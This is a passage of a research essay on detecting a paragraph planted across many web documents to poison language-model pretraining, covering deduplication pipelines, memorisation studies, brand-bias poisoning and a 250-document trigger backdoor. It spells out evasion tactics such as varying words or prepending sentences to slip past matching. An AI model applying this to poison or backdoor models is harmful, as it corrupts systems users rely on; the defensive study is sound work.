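# Detecting one passage planted in many otherwise original documents

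## The problem: one paragraph, many different pages

A language model learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text that developers mostly copy from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to influence a future model. One way is to write a *planted passage*, a short text placed in many documents to influence a model that trains on them. It might be a paragraph that appears in hundreds of web pages whose remaining text is original and varied. Each otherwise original document that contains the passage is a *host document*.

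Developers already look for repeated text in their corpora and remove some or all of the copies, a step called *deduplication*. Most compare entire documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* that this is a weakness, because repeated content often covers only part of a document. A planted passage is an extreme case, since it may fill a tenth of its page while the rest resembles nothing else in the corpus.

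### From web pages to training text

Most corpora begin with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores what it downloads. The October 2026 release from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes such archives, contains 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes before compression. Developers usually combine many releases. They then extract the readable text from each page's code, filter out pages they consider bad, and remove duplicates. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on processing Common Crawl data, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely the same.

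The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, repeated their own text, contained common spam phrases or weren't in English. That left about 39 billion. A fluent passage planted on a fluent page breaks none of these rules. It passes the repetition check because it needs to appear only once on each page.

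Deduplication then cut the Olmo 3 corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion in three passes. The first removed exact copies of whole documents, which made up 67% of the pool. The second removed nearly identical documents, such as an article that several sites had published under different headers. Only the third searched within documents for identical stretches of at least 500 bytes (roughly 500 characters of English), and it cut 14% of the remaining text.

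The order of the steps varies. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, the developers clean pages by rule, deduplicate, and then filter again with trained models. For its Beam model, the company Reflection removes exact copies straight after text extraction, and that step alone reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

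A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English.

### Why developers deduplicate

Training repeatedly on the same text uses computing time, teaches the model little and makes it more likely to reproduce that text word for word. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorised text. The report on *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, lists control over repetition as the first benefit, since developers can choose which documents to repeat once every document is unique. It also mentions keeping test questions out of the training data and avoiding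 a known effect in which repeated data makes a model's error on unseen text rise partway through training.

Control also matters here because developers repeat documents during training. Beam's corpus holds 13.7 trillion unique tokens, but the model trained on 23.8 trillion, repeating the English web portion about one and a half times on average. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates aggressively, then repeated documents that scored well for quality. The number of copies in a corpus can therefore understate how often a model is trained on a passage, especially if the host documents are high-quality.

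Developers chose their deduplication tools and settings to save computing time, protect their tests and limit recitation, not to stop an adversary. Settings that do all three well can still leave a planted passage in place.

### A sentence that appeared 61,036 times

The pattern also occurs without anyone planning it. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a web corpus from 2019 with about 360 million documents. Its builders deduplicated it below the level of the document. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they report that they discarded all but one of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure a little differently, as hashing each paragraph and removing the ones that collided. (A *hash* is a short number that a program computes from a text. Identical texts always get the same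 hash, and different texts almost never do.)

Two years later, Lee and colleagues searched C4 for identical passages of any kind. They found a 61-word passage of clumsy advice about wedding decoration that appeared word for word 61,036 times in the training portion and another 61 times in the validation portion, which developers use to check a model's progress.

Lee and colleagues say only that the earlier methods were too weak for the subtler kinds of duplicate. The wording of the passage suggests a plausible explanation for how it got through. The repeated text starts mid-sentence and then contains just one complete sentence. The words before it presumably changed from page to page. If so, the paragraphs around it differed and got different hashes, and a rule about three-sentence spans would have needed more identical text on either side. The advice reads like filler from automatically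 generated pages, and there is no sign that anyone aimed it at a language model, but someone who wanted to target one could easily plant text the same way.

By the rule of thumb for tokens, those copies come to about 5 million tokens in a corpus of roughly 175 billion, or nearly 3,000 in every 100 million. That is a very large count for a single passage. Someone planting a passage deliberately could use far fewer copies.

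### 250 pages in a trillion tokens

Suppose someone writes a paragraph of 100 words, about 600 characters or 130 tokens. They place it in 250 web pages, each with 900 words of original text on a different subject. All 250 pages end up in a corpus of one trillion tokens. The planted text then amounts to

250 × 130 = 32,500 tokens,

and its share of the corpus is

32,500 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000000325,

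or about 3 tokens in every 100 million. This share is the *poison rate*: the fraction of training tokens that come from planted text. It leaves out the original text around the passage. Counting the host documents whole would give a figure ten times as large, so it is worth checking which of the two a given number refers to.

The wedding advice made up nearly 900 times as large a share of C4 as the planted paragraph would of a trillion-token corpus. A trillion tokens is modest by current standards. In a corpus with as many unique tokens as Beam's, the copies on the same 250 pages would make up about one token in 400 million. Nobody deduplicating for efficiency would bother to remove them, since that would save only 32,500 tokens of training.

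The planted passage also sits among a great deal of harmless repetition. Wang and colleagues split a corpus into lines after document-level deduplication and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%. If the trillion-token corpus has a similar make-up, about 110 billion of its tokens are frequently repeated text, compared with 32,500 from the planted passage. When Wang and colleagues read samples of the most frequent repeats, they found mostly page templates, navigation menus, copyright and licence statements, advertisements and automatic messages. Text like this, which repeats for ordinary reasons, is called *boilerplate*. Finding repeated lines is therefore easier than picking out the planted passage, because a search that returned every repeated line would return far more boilerplate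 than planted text.

### What to compare

Every search for repeated text needs a unit of comparison. The largest in common use is the document. Paragraphs, lines and sentences are smaller, and a program can separate them at blank lines, line breaks and full stops, respectively. The most flexible unit is the *substring*, a run of consecutive characters or tokens that can start and end anywhere.

Developers often compare several units in turn to find duplicates. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, was deduplicated first by web address, then by exact matches of whole documents, and finally by exact matches of paragraphs. The paragraph step targeted boilerplate, such as the byline under all of one author's articles, and removed 18.7% of paragraphs.

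If the planted paragraph stands by itself between blank lines on each of the 250 pages, comparing paragraphs will group all 250 copies together. But if the planter puts an original sentence in front of it on each page, without a line break, all 250 paragraphs will be different and the same comparison will find nothing. Comparing sentences or searching for shared substrings would still work.

### Exact and approximate matching

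Exact matching finds text that is identical, character for character or token for token. To find repeated paragraphs or other fixed units, a program can hash each unit and count how often each hash occurs. This doesn't work for substrings, because a repeat can begin anywhere. The standard tool for finding them is the *suffix array*, a list of every starting position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. Positions followed by the same words end up next to each other, so a program can find long repeats by comparing neighbours in the list.

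Exact matching misses a copied passage if someone has changed a few words. Lee and colleagues cite two pages from C4 that advertise holiday flights in the same sentences, but with different countries, months and airports. A copy of a passage with some words changed, added or removed is a *near-duplicate passage*, and finding one requires approximate matching.

Most approximate methods start by breaking text into *shingles*, overlapping runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. With *n* = 3, "the bridge closed at noon on Friday" gives five shingles: "the bridge closed", "bridge closed at", "closed at noon", "at noon on" and "noon on Friday". Changing Friday to Monday leaves four of the five unchanged. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that appear in either text. Here that is 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

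*Containment* instead measures the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. The fragment "closed at noon on" has two shingles, and both occur in the Friday sentence, so its containment there is 1. The Jaccard similarity of the same pair is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, because it also counts the longer text's other three shingles. The gap is much wider for a short passage in a long page.

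Comparing every pair of documents in a corpus of billions is infeasible. *MinHash with banding* avoids this by compressing each text's set of shingles into a few hash values, arranged so that similar texts are likely to collide. *FOLD* (2026), a paper on deduplicating growing collections, describes the usual workflow, in which a program groups documents that collide and checks similarity only within each group. Other methods work on smaller pieces of text. A *fingerprint* is a hash of a short stretch of text, which a program stores to find other occurrences of that text. An *anchor*, often called a seed in the literature, is a short exact match that a program extends into a longer approximate one.

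Developers often split a large corpus into *shards*, parts that they can process separately, and some methods then compare text only within a shard. Olmo 3's developers used 57 shards for their substring search. Copies of a passage in different shards are never compared, so a search can find far fewer copies than the corpus contains.

### Known and unknown passages

The task is much easier for someone who already has the passage. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine for very large text collections that counts the occurrences of any string and retrieves the documents containing it. Search time does not depend on the size of the collection. A developer who had the planted paragraph could use such a search engine to list the 250 pages.

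Developers do something similar when they check that test questions have not leaked into their training data. Reflection's engineers deduplicated Beam's corpus by comparing whole documents with each other. They checked separately for leaked test material by measuring containment, and removed any training document that had at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token shingles. *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that this measure can detect test text inside a much longer document because the surrounding content doesn't dilute the match. The same check would flag all 250 host documents if someone added the planted paragraph to the list of test items.

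Usually nobody can search for the planted paragraph directly, because nobody knows it exists. The search then has to compare the corpus with itself and report whatever repeats, which takes more computation and returns mostly boilerplate. A lookup that finds nothing can also mislead, because it rules out only the strings searched for, not a passage whose wording nobody has guessed.

### The order of the work

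Anyone running such a search should first decide what size and number of repetitions matter. That depends on how few copies can affect a model, and a search that ignores anything under 1,000 copies would miss the 250 pages. The next step is to choose a matching method, which depends mostly on whether to expect identical copies or edited ones. The searcher then sets thresholds for how long a match must be, how close, and in how many documents. Loose thresholds bring in more boilerplate and strict ones miss copies, so somebody has to sort the matches afterwards, by program or by reading them. The last step is removal, and ordinary deduplication practices are poorly suited to it. Olmo 3's developers kept at least one copy of every repeated stretch, which is sensible for a licence notice but makes little sense for a planted passage.

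## How many copies a model needs to remember a passage

A passage shared by 250 documents in a trillion tokens can matter only if the model retains some of it. Researchers have tested retention by inserting known texts into training data a known number of times and then checking the model for traces of the wording. Whether repeated text also changes a model's claims or preferences is a separate question.

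### Extraction and membership inference

An *extraction* test checks whether a model can continue a text from its training data. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage, has it repeatedly add the most probable next token, and compares the result with the real continuation. Strict versions require an exact match, and looser ones score similarity.

*Membership inference* doesn't require the model to write anything. The tester checks whether the model assigns higher probabilities to a passage than to comparable text from outside the training data. The usual measure is the *loss*, which for a passage of L tokens is

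loss = −(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the loss would be about 3.0. If training on the passage raised those probabilities to 1 in 10, the loss would fall to 2.3. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so a common refinement, the ratio method, divides the loss by the loss of a second model on the same passage.

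Researchers measure how well such a score works by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the score ranks a random passage from the training data as more familiar than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the score ranks every such pair correctly. An AUC of 0.75 means the score ranks three out of four pairs correctly, not that the model has memorised 75% of the passages.

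The two tests can give very different results for the same model. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on books that contained ten exact copies of each invented 100-token passage. Membership inference separated these passages from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.96. But when the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens, its continuations had an average similarity of 0.21 to the real ones, on a scale where 1 is identical. After a single copy, the similarity was 0.12. A model can therefore retain a clear statistical trace of a passage that it can't reproduce, and someone who tests for a planted passage only by prompting for it may wrongly conclude that the passage had no effect.

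### Traps hidden in books

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. An author plants invented passages, called *copyright traps*, in a work so that membership inference can later show whether a model trained on that work.

The researchers used another language model to write traps of 25, 50 and 100 tokens. They inserted each one at random points in a single book, between 1 and 1,000 times, and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and went through the books twice, so 1,000 copies in a book meant 2,000 exposures. For comparison they wrote similar passages and kept them out of the training data. The ratio method gave these AUCs:

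| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Each figure compares 500 traps with 500 unseen passages, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The 100-token traps score 0.55 after one copy and no higher after ten, which suggests that some of that row's excess over 0.5 doesn't come from memory. The only clear effects are at 1,000 copies for the two longer lengths and, more weakly, at 100 copies for the longest. Repeating a genuine 50-token excerpt from the book 100 times had no measurable effect either (0.492), so the weak results weren't caused by the traps being out of place.

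Traps with unusual wording were easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Many of the most detectable traps were far stranger than ordinary prose, so a fluent planted paragraph would have an AUC near the lower end of that range unless it contained an oddity such as an invented name or a strange slogan.

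Meeus and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, a small model with a very large training set, because they wanted a model that memorises little. Packing all the copies into one book may also have weakened the effect. The books averaged 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double the length of a typical one. CroissantLLM trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, and each stretch of such a book would hold about ten copies. A model can predict the later copies in a stretch by copying from the first, so it probably learns less from these ten than it would from ten copies on different pages.

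### Passages scattered through a web corpus

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) scattered the copies of each text through the training data. Hubble is a set of open models built for research on memorisation. The main ones have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each combination has a standard model and a second one whose training data contains extra texts, including book passages, invented biographies and questions from published tests. The researchers randomly chose which texts to insert and how many times (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), and held others back for comparison. They also removed web documents that already contained any of the texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

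Training data reaches a model as a long string of documents with a marker between them. Wei and colleagues placed each insert between two documents, with markers on both sides, like a short document of its own. They put no more than one insert in any stretch of training text. The 818,000 inserts totaled 79.9 million tokens, averaging about 98 tokens each.

For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, membership inference using the plain loss gave these AUCs:

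| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is nearly undetectable, and by 64 copies the separation is almost perfect. A more sensitive scoring method raised the figures for the book passages to 0.62 at 4 copies and 0.81 at 16.

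Extraction again took more copies than membership inference. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, passages from Wikipedia had a measurably lower loss after 4 copies, but a difference in word-for-word recall appeared only at 16 copies.

These results look much worse for a defender than the copyright traps do. At the average insert length, 64 copies make up about 1.3 of every 100 million tokens in the 500-billion-token corpus. The most frequent traps made up about 7 of every 100 million tokens in CroissantLLM's training data, yet reached only 0.75. Corpus size can't explain this, because the traps had the larger share. Hubble's model is six times as large as CroissantLLM, and its copies were spread out instead of placed in one book. I expect both matter, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed.

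A passage planted in 250 web pages sits inside other text, like a trap, and appears only once in each place, like a Hubble insert. Neither study tested that combination, but Hubble is the closer match, at least in how the copies are spaced.

### Corpus size, model size and timing

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into the smaller and larger corpora to see how memorisation changes when the number of copies stays the same and the rest of the corpus grows. On nearly every test, the model trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach the same level of memorisation. They conclude that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend larger corpora to dilute sensitive data.

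Larger models memorise more, which counteracts the dilution from a larger corpus. With the corpus held at 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and it began memorising at fewer copies. Developers who enlarge the corpus often enlarge the model too, so they can't rely on dilution alone to prevent memorisation.

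When the copies appear in training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the copies to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them. Versions saved earlier in training did show traces, which faded after the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread across the whole run.

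In a thoroughly shuffled corpus, 250 host documents would appear throughout training and keep reinforcing the model's memory of the passage. A developer who saves a collection for the end of training should search it more strictly, since copies there have more effect and the model has little time left to forget them.

### Copies that differ

Someone planting a passage may change a few words in each copy, and ordinary web text also contains many near-duplicate passages. Shilov and colleagues measured how much near-duplicates contribute to a model's memory of the original wording. They took finished models and continued pretraining them on 100 books containing 8.8 million tokens in total. As in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a small dataset, a few copies can make up a large share of the new data.

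For each 100-token passage, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered ones at random places in one book. The alterations replaced some of the tokens with others that fit the context, usually in different places in each copy. They then ran the experiment again with between one and ten exact copies, to see how many it took to produce the same AUC. If one exact copy and nine altered ones have the same effect as ν exact copies, each altered copy is worth

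ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

of an exact one. In one run with ten tokens replaced, ν was 6.36, so each altered copy counted for about 0.60. The averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the main model in the study, were as follows:

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | AUC | Value of each altered copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
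| 100 | 0.61 | 0 |

In the last row nothing of the original survives in the nine altered copies, so 0.61 is the effect of the one exact copy.

The AUCs are a poor guide to a web corpus. Ten copies of 100 tokens make up more than 11,000 of every 100 million tokens in these books, whereas the paragraph on 250 pages makes up about 3. Shilov and colleagues also chose learning rates (how strongly each batch of text changes the model) that would produce substantial memorisation. The relative values are more likely to carry over, because they changed little between learning rates and across models from four families. They ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with ten tokens replaced, and from 0.13 to 0.19 with fifty replaced. However, all these models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

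Other kinds of editing also left much of the effect in place. When the researchers split a passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between neighboring pieces, each copy counted for 0.70 of an exact copy. When they deleted 20 evenly spaced tokens, so that no more than four consecutive tokens matched the original, each copy counted for 0.38. Shilov and colleagues call this *mosaic memory* because the model seems to assemble the passage from overlapping fragments. A search for long exact matches can therefore miss copies that still affect the model.

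Near-duplicates are common. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared word for word about 1,000 times. After scanning 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence also had about 4,000 near-duplicates that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ in little but the name and a few facts.

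### Wording matters more than meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that copies that kept the meaning counted for only modestly more than copies that garbled it. With ten tokens replaced, copies with plausible substitutes counted for 0.65 and copies with random ones for 0.54. Replacing five more tokens with plausible substitutes made a slightly larger difference, lowering the value from 0.65 to 0.52.

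Full paraphrases counted for even less. GPT-4o's paraphrases counted for 0.34 each, and those from Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, for 0.13. GPT-4o's also kept more of the original wording, with an average of 29 of the original four-token runs, compared with about 8 for Llama's. A copy with 15 random tokens in it counted for more than any of the paraphrases (0.43), even though the random tokens badly damage its meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might depend more on meaning.

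Hubble offers some evidence on this from pretraining, although it measures something different. Wei and colleagues trained models on many reworded versions of the same biographies, and the models could often supply personal details when asked. When the question gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on high numbers of reworded copies did better than the one trained on exact copies. However, models trained on paraphrases of test questions failed to answer the original questions.

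I don't think the biographies contradict mosaic memory. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had retained a particular sequence of words, while Wei and colleagues tested whether it could retrieve a fact. Rewording a planted passage weakens the model's memory of the wording, but the model may still remember the content.

### The shortest passage and the lowest count worth searching for

The copyright traps provide the best evidence on length, because neither of the other studies varied it systematically. Traps of 25 tokens left almost no trace after 1,000 copies, while traps of 50 tokens left a modest one. About 50 tokens, or 38 words, is therefore a reasonable starting minimum, though a larger model might well retain something shorter. Some developers set a much higher minimum. Olmo 3's substring search, for example, uses 500 bytes, which would have excluded most or all of the traps,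 since even a 100-token trap is only about 400 characters long by the usual rule of thumb.

Hubble is the better guide to the number of copies. In its larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, 4 copies left a faint trace, 16 a clear one and 64 an almost unmistakable one. If only the share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies there would correspond to 32 in a trillion tokens and about 440 in the 13.7 trillion unique tokens of Beam's corpus. The paragraph on 250 pages would correspond to 125 copies in Hubble's larger corpus, well within the range where membership inference almost never failed.

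I would set the minimum at about 16 copies whatever the size of the corpus, rather than raise it in proportion. This is safer because Wei and colleagues compared only two corpus sizes, which is too few to establish an exact rule, and because larger models remember text from fewer copies. However, it will return far more boilerplate.

These counts include only copies that a model trains on. The researchers put their texts into data that was ready for training, so no later cleaning step removed any. If a developer trains on the same web pages twice, each copy should count twice. Altered copies should count for less. Based on GPT-Neo's figures, if every one of the 250 pages carried a version with a tenth of its tokens changed, together they would be equivalent to about 160 exact copies. With half the tokens changed, they would be equivalent to nearly 50.

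## Whether repeated passages change what a model says

Remembering a passage is different from adopting its claim. In one test on the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and added only one of each pair to the training data. After as few as 4 copies, the models began to favour the version they had trained on. Both versions make the same claim, so this preference is only about wording. To find out whether a model has adopted a claim, a researcher has to ask about it in words that weren't in the training text.

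### Forty short texts about two brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran the experiment closest to a planted passage. They picked one brand to promote from each of three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the promoted brand for reasons such as comfort, safety or cost. They put 40 of these texts into the training data and kept 20 for testing.

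They then trained models of five sizes from scratch on ordinary web text, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. The planted text for each model promoted one brand. To test each model, they gave it a held-out question and compared the probability of an answer that favoured the promoted brand with that of the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the promoted brand about half the time, and models trained without planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

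Graf and colleagues give the planted text as a share of tokens, but the number of copies is easy to estimate. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the texts averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. For the smallest model at the lowest rate, this gives

40 × 65,000,000 = 2.6 billion training tokens,

2.6 billion × 0.00001 = 26,000 planted tokens,

26,000 / (50 × 40) = 13 copies of each text.

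The same calculation gives 260 copies for the largest model. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved towards the promoted brand, compared with a clean model of the same size, with the estimated number of copies of each text in brackets.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 (13) | 9.5 (130) | 18.6 (1,300) |
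| 150 million | 4.7 (30) | 16.0 (300) | 20.1 (3,000) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (52) | 15.1 (520) | 19.6 (5,200) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (142) | 17.6 (1,420) | 20.7 (14,200) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (260) | 18.7 (2,600) | 19.0 (26,000) |

The held-out questions gave new reasons to prefer the brand, so the models had learned more than the wording of 40 fixed texts. It is less clear how much more, because the planted answers and the test answers both contain phrases like "better than Renault". A model that had only learned to predict "Citroen" at the start of such a sentence would also pass. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities and didn't check which brand the models would recommend when generating their own answers.

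The planted texts were also probably separate documents. Graf and colleagues describe mixing them into the training data as a share of its tokens and mention no host pages in this part of the study. In another part, they put comments into copies of real web pages, but only to test whether the comments would survive data cleaning. In a host document, the passage would follow several hundred words about something else, which could strengthen or weaken its effect.

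### What remains after instruction tuning

The figures in the table are for *base models*, which have only been through pretraining. Most people use models that have also had *instruction tuning*, in which developers train them further on example conversations. When Graf and colleagues did this with conversations that contained no planted text, most of the effect disappeared. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shifts of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6. More of the effect remained in smaller models. For example, at the highest rate, the shift in the 65-million-parameter model fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

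The clean models scored between 51.3% and 56.5% after tuning, depending on their size. A shift of two or three points, averaged over only three pairs of brands, is hard to distinguish from that variation.

All of these results come from texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried removing the user and assistant labels, so that each question and answer read like ordinary prose. They tested this version only at the highest rate. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model shifted by 18.2 points, but after instruction tuning the shift was −0.3, essentially zero. A planted paragraph on a web page would probably look more like this unlabelled version.

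Some of the loss may come from a change in the test format. The base models answered questions in the same format as their planted texts, while the tuned models answered them in a chat format. This can't explain all of the loss, since the 65-million-parameter model went through the same change and kept 9.0 of its 17.7 points.

### Copies or share of the corpus

The Hubble models remembered inserted texts less well when trained on a larger corpus. A larger corpus would also protect against planted claims if their effect depends on their share of the corpus. If only the number of copies matters, the same 250 pages are as dangerous in a corpus of ten trillion tokens as in a corpus of one trillion.

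The results from Graf and colleagues count against the rate alone. At 0.001%, all five models trained on the same share of planted text, yet the shift rose from 3.0 points in the smallest to 11.2 in the largest. The number of copies rose with it, from 13 to 260. Their experiment also happens to contain four pairs of models that trained on similar numbers of copies at rates ten times apart:

| Copies of each text | Shift at the higher rate | Shift at the lower rate |
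| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 and 142 | 9.5 (65 million parameters) | 11.1 (709 million) |
| 300 and 260 | 16.0 (150 million) | 11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| 1,300 and 1,420 | 18.6 (65 million) | 17.6 (709 million) |
| 3,000 and 2,600 | 20.1 (150 million) | 18.7 (1.3 billion) |

Three of the four pairs differ by less than two points, as they would if the effect depended on the number of copies. But the last two rows are weak evidence either way, because the shift levels off near 20 points in every model. In the second row, the higher rate had a clearly larger effect.

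Model size is a bigger problem because, in every row, the model with the lower rate is also about ten times as large. Larger models remember more wording from the same number of copies, and if they also pick up claims more readily, their size could offset the dilution. Separating the two effects requires keeping the model the same and changing only the amount of clean text around the planted text.

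### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with a different kind of planted text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, the *trigger*.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by *perplexity*, which is low for text the model predicts well and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown.

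With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The results with 250 documents were similar across model sizes, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference. Changing the amount of clean text for a given model also made little difference.

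Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data containing between 0.1% and 5% planted text. The number of planted documents again predicted success much better than the percentage did. The main exception was that the attack needed more documents when many of them were packed into the same *batch*, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In a shuffled corpus of a trillion tokens, 250 host documents would nearly all fall into different batches, so each copy would have its full effect.

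The figure of 250 does not carry over directly to 250 copies of a paragraph, because host documents are original except for one repeated passage, and the documents in this experiment were built differently. Each experimental document opened with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Only the trigger was the same in every document, so a search for repeated passages would have found nothing longer. The documents were also much longer than a paragraph. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the 250 documents contained 420,000 planted tokens, 13 times as many as the 250-page example.

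Backdoor results are also weaker evidence about beliefs, because nothing else in the corpus competes with a backdoor. If the trigger is a string that people don't otherwise use, more clean text gives the model no further examples of what normally follows it. But a larger web corpus contains more comparisons of Citroen and Renault, and many of them contradict a planted claim that Citroen makes better cars. The number of copies needed to shift a belief may therefore grow with the corpus even if the number needed for a backdoor stays the same.

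The figure doesn't apply to every backdoor, either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a more complex backdoor activated on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training when planted text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the corpus. The language-switching backdoor gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

### Claims the model has reason to doubt

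Graf and colleagues based their brand test on *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which had tested planting beliefs without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs with a factual answer, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. For the factual pairs, they always promoted the wrong answer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, 40 for training and 10 for testing. They inserted the questions and answers as separate chat-style documents at random positions in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters.

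The models favoured the promoted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The bias survived instruction tuning and a further round of training on preferred answers. This result is more worrying than Graf and colleagues', but Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on beliefs only at a poison rate of 0.1%, which here means 100 million planted tokens, about 3,000 times as many as on the 250 pages. They also found an attack that worked at 0.001%, but it was the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues later used.

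Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when true and false statements compete directly. They continued pretraining finished models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on a corpus made up entirely of statements about 52 well-established facts, written in many styles. Some statements gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as 1922 for the end of the First World War.

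When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens. That is only about three times as much text as on the 250 pages, but the models were training on nothing else.

These shares are too high to compare with poison rates in a web corpus, but they may be realistic for a narrow subject. Since every document concerned the same few facts, 10% here means 10% of the training text about those facts. A planted passage about a little-known company could easily make up more than half of a corpus's text about that company, even if it is a negligible share of the whole corpus. This local share may matter more than the total number of copies or the overall poison rate. The experiment doesn't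 prove this, because training runs with a higher share of false statements also contained a larger number of them.

### One text repeated or many texts with the same claim

A planter could write many different texts that make the same claim instead of repeating one passage. Several recent experiments compare the two approaches, and repetition mostly does worse.

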